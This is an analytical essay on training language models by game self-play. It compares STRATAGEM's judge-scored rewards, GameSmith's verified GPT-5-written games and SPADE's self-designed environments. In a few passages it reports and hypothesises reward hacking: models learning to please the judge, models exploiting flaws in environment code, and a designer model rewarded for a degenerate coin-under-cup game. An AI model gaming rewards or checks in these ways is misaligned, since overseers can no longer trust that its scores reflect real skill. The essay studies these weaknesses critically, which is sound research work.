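A model can win a game through habits that are useless outside it. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for winning can't distinguish rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" from methods such as listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values. Training strengthens whichever the model used when it won.

Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read a sample of the games and give two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn. If A is the result of the game minus the running average for that seat, training uses

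A·φ + 0.2ψ.

A win with A = 1 and ψ = 0 counts in full if the reasoning was abstract (φ = 1) and not at all if it was pure habit (φ = 0). The multiplication treats losses the same way. The first score therefore makes the model learn mostly from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost, rather than rewarding abstraction directly. The second score adds or subtracts points whatever the result, so a lost game with φ = 0 and ψ = 1 earns 0.2.

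Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games. On the eight tests that SPIRAL used, the model averaged 33.1% before training, 37.5% after they ran SPIRAL's own code, 40.8% with the first score added and 43.3% with both. This seems to confirm that rewarding only wins is too crude. But their run of SPIRAL gained only 4.4 points, while the original run by Liu and colleagues gained 10.5 from almost the same starting point and reached 44.5%. Feng and colleagues' run was shorter and used two graphics processors instead of eight, which may have left more room for the new scores to help. Some of the tests are also small. On one set of 30 competition problems, the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers.

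The method also makes a model's judgement part of the reward again, which using a game engine had avoided. Claude and Gemini models largely agreed with GPT-4's scores on about 200 games, and five human graders rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract than that of the model trained with SPIRAL's code. These results make GPT-4's scores more credible, but a model could still learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, as Zhou's models did. Raising the weight on ψ from 0.2 to 0.3 also lowered performance on most of the tests.

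### Writing games inside a fixed frame

Three games are a narrow basis for general reasoning, and writing more by hand is slow. Li and colleagues therefore built GameSmith, a system in which GPT-5 writes new games. GPT-5 fills in a few functions in one of three templates, each based on one of SPIRAL's games. Fixed code does the rest, including assigning the rewards and deciding what each player sees.

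In the card template, the fixed code deals the cards, hides each hand, runs the betting and pays the winner. GPT-5 writes only the function that ranks the hands. In one of the resulting games, the winner is the player whose cards add up closest to a target without exceeding it. In the board template, GPT-5 writes the rules for which squares are legal, what a move does and when someone has won. In one new board game, Clampdown, a player can capture an opposing stone by trapping it between two others. In the negotiation template, GPT-5 writes the rule for turning goods into points, which might give a bonus for each complete set.

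GPT-5 has two roles. As designer, it writes the rules in English, and as engineer, it writes the code. If the code fails a test, the engineer receives the test's output and can revise the code up to five times.

### Checking that the code follows the rules

Most of the tests use a method called seed-paired replay. A seed is a number that determines every random event in a program, such as the order of the cards. The test starts two copies of a game from the same seed, makes the same moves in both and compares what happens. The main checks are:

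- Presentation: if one copy uses different symbols or coordinates, the result must stay the same.
- Hidden information: if one copy gives the opponent different hidden cards, the first player must see exactly the same text until the cards are revealed.
- Changed rules: if one copy has a different rule, at least one result must change.

A separate check has simple programs play the game, each trying to maximise its own score, and requires a winner in at least a quarter of the games. Li and colleagues added it after finding a negotiation game in which every possible trade left one side worse off. The game passed the other checks because players who moved at random still traded, but sensible players never did, so all their games ended in draws.

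None of these checks would detect a game that always names the wrong winner, because the rewards would still add up to zero, illegal moves would still bring a penalty and every game would still end. To catch such mistakes, a second model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version of the game from the English rules without seeing GPT-5's code. The two programs then play out the same moves from 60 seeds, and GameSmith rejects the game if any result differs.

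Li and colleagues tested the whole procedure by deliberately adding faults to SPIRAL's three games. The checks detected all 30 faulty versions, but only the comparison with the second program detected the three that reversed the winner.

Code that reverses the winner does more harm to a language model than it would to AlphaZero. A program that learns only from results would learn the game as coded, and the guarantee from equal seats would still hold for that game. A language model reads the English rules before it plays. If three in a row wins under those rules but the code gives the win to the other player, training penalizes the model for following its instructions. Word problems have the same weakness when their formal version doesn't match their wording.

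The second program can't reveal a misreading that both models share. Li and colleagues therefore checked the code for ten of the accepted games against the rules by hand, and eight matched exactly. In one of the other two, the code ended the game when a player had no legal move, a situation the rules didn't cover. In the other, it rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. Both discrepancies are minor, but the check covered only ten games.

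Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, addressed the same gap when training a three-billion-parameter model to turn written rules into code. They first played each program at random 100 times, looking for contradictions such as an unfinished game with no legal moves. A stronger model also used the rules to write roughly five short test scenarios per game, such as a win, a draw by move limit or an illegal move. Random play can reveal contradictions, but the scenarios are needed to catch code that is consistent but wrong, and five scenarios cover little of a complicated game. Training improved how well the programs followed the rules, though games with hidden information remained difficult.

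The software also has to enforce the game's rules, because language models sometimes exploit flaws in the software, as Roth, Samanta and colleagues found in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026).

### How many generated games survive

GPT-5 proposed 80 games and produced code for 76 of them. Of these, 75 passed the replay tests, but GameSmith admitted only 26. The published rejection records account for only a few of the other 49, so it's unclear how many were dropped because they were faulty.

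In an earlier project, GG-Bench (2025), Vivek Verma and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 two-player games. Li and colleagues report that 126 passed filters that tested whether a game ran, how long it took and whether a trained player could beat it. Verma and colleagues checked only ten games by hand to see whether the code matched the description. The two projects used different filters, so their pass rates aren't directly comparable. Rejecting many games only wastes computation. The danger comes from faulty games that pass the filters, as in the gate experiment with Python programs.

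The 26 new games and SPIRAL's three make 29 families, which GameSmith expands into 336 variants. Of these, 86 change a rule and 77 change the size, for example by enlarging the board. The other 173 change only the presentation, such as the marks on the board, so they aren't new games, but they help a language model learn that symbols don't matter.

### How much of the gain came from self-play

Li and colleagues trained their models in two stages. First, the larger Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to imitate its written reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play with reinforcement learning.

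The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The second column is for models that learned from the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems. Each set of the teacher's material had the same total length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. The last column adds self-play to the training used in the column before it.

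| Model | Before training | Teacher's non-game solutions | Teacher's play, SPIRAL's games | Teacher's play, GameSmith's games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17.0 from imitating the teacher and 2.4 from self-play. The other models gained between 0.3 and 2.8 points from self-play. The researchers reported the best of several saved versions from each self-play run but the final version from each imitation run, which slightly favours self-play. But Qwen3-4B-Base stayed above its starting score at every check, so its gain isn't only due to picking the best version.

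Most of the gain from the teacher's data didn't depend on games either. Training on its solutions to ordinary problems raised the same model's score by 15.3 points, only 1.7 fewer than training on its play in the generated games. For the Mistral model, ordinary problems were better by 5.8 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to games, because the ordinary problems came from eight collections with known answers and the researchers kept only correct solutions, while the games needed no answer keys.

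When Li and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to answer without reasoning first, and its score fell to 28.8, far below its score before training. The benefit of the first stage therefore came from the teacher's written reasoning. As the paper describes this stage, the student imitated the teacher's decisions for both players, regardless of who won, so the result that the engine certifies did not affect it. That result was used only during self-play, which produced the smaller part of the gain.

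### Why many games need a different average

Even the 2.4 points depended on a new way of calculating the average that training subtracts from each result. SPIRAL's separate running averages work when a model plays three games thousands of times, but GameSmith has so many variants that the model plays each only a few times during training, too few for a reliable average. With SPIRAL's method, self-play on the generated games added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores of two other models fell.

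The new method, called CRAB, combines two estimates of the expected result. One is the average y of the other games played on the same variant in the same training step. The other is a prediction m, based on how variants with similar rules and sizes have turned out before. If there are K other games, the combined estimate is

b = (Ky + κm)/(K + κ),

where κ determines how much weight the prediction gets. The researchers set κ to 4 and played each variant five times per step, so K was also 4 and the two estimates counted equally. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, b would be 0.3 and a win would count as 0.7. The method then subtracts half of a rough estimate of how good the position was, so that a win from a poor position counts for more. In a test with a fixed model, the mean squared error of b was 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the average alone and 0.129 for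 the prediction alone.

### Variety and skill at the games themselves

A larger variety of games helped. With the amount of play held constant, models that learned from the teacher's play in four families of games averaged 59.1, and those that learned from 23 families averaged 63.5. Adding more play stopped helping after about 1,000 examples. The RLVE experiments with generated puzzles showed a similar benefit from variety.

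Variety also reduced draws during self-play. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from roughly a tenth of games to between 25% and 31% by the end of training, since good play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw. When nearly every game is a draw, the results give little information about which moves were better. On the generated games, draws averaged about 15% or less at both the start and the end of training.

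Li and colleagues also tested whether training made Qwen3-4B-Base better at the games themselves. The model played 54 variants that it hadn't trained on against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The table shows the share of best-of-three contests that each version won.

| Games used in training | After imitating the teacher | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three | 26.7% | 33.5% |
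| All 29 families | 39.7% | 42.5% |

Self-play improved the results by a few points, but both versions still lost more often than they won. An illegal move or an overlong answer counted as a loss, and the model trained on SPIRAL's games lost a quarter of its board games this way. Those losses were correct under the rules of the test, but they don't show how much strategy the games required, because the model had failed to keep track of the board or finish in time.

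### When the model also writes the reward

GPT-5 writes all of GameSmith's games before training starts and receives no reward for them. In *SPADE*, the model in training writes its own environments and receives more reward when they are the right difficulty for it. Each environment is a Python program that sets the starting state, the effect of every action and the reward for success. The model also writes a hint, then plays the environment alone, sometimes with the hint and sometimes without.

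The designer's reward depends partly on regret, which is the player's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. In one task about tuning an audio system, the player averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is close to zero if the player has already mastered the task or can't do it even with help. The rest of the reward depends on the player's win rate without the hint.

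The hint gives some protection against impossible tasks, because the regret is positive only if the player succeeds with it. But the same model writes the task, the reward and the hint, and games only have to pass checks that the code is valid and runs. Suppose the designer writes a game in which a coin is always under the left of two cups, without telling the player. A player who guesses wins half the time, which earns the designer the full reward for difficulty, and a hint that the hider prefers the left raises the win rate to 100%. The designer would earn a high reward for a game that teaches only where the coin is.

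The proposer is thus free to choose the rules, much as a proposer of word problems is free to choose the wording. A game engine still determines every result, but the proposer now writes the engine too. These games also have only one player, so the guarantee from equal seats doesn't apply.

*SPADE* nevertheless improved its models. The table shows average scores for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight tests, using the best saved version from each variation of the system.

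| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| RLVE's hand-written environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| *SPADE* without source documents | 53.5 |
| *SPADE* without memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| *SPADE* without memory or training for the designer | 40.5 |
| Full *SPADE* | 58.3 |

The model gained an average of 13.2 points on the four tests made up of generated puzzles that resemble the training games, and 2.9 on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and programming. It therefore did improve on tasks less like the games, but by much less than the overall average suggests.

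The version with an untrained designer did worse than no training. It also lacked the memory, so it's unclear which change was responsible. But a designer with no reward to exploit can evidently still write harmful training material.

The trained designer made its tasks harder partly by giving the player less information. Early in training, 25% of its physics environments stated the formula the player needed, and by the end only 5% did. The added difficulty can be useful if the player can work out the formula by experimenting, which many of these environments allow.

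Without source documents, the designer eventually produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By a statistical measure of variety, 100 of its environments were equivalent to only about four different ones, compared with 68 for the full system. The full system drew on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, so much of the variety in its games came from text people had written.
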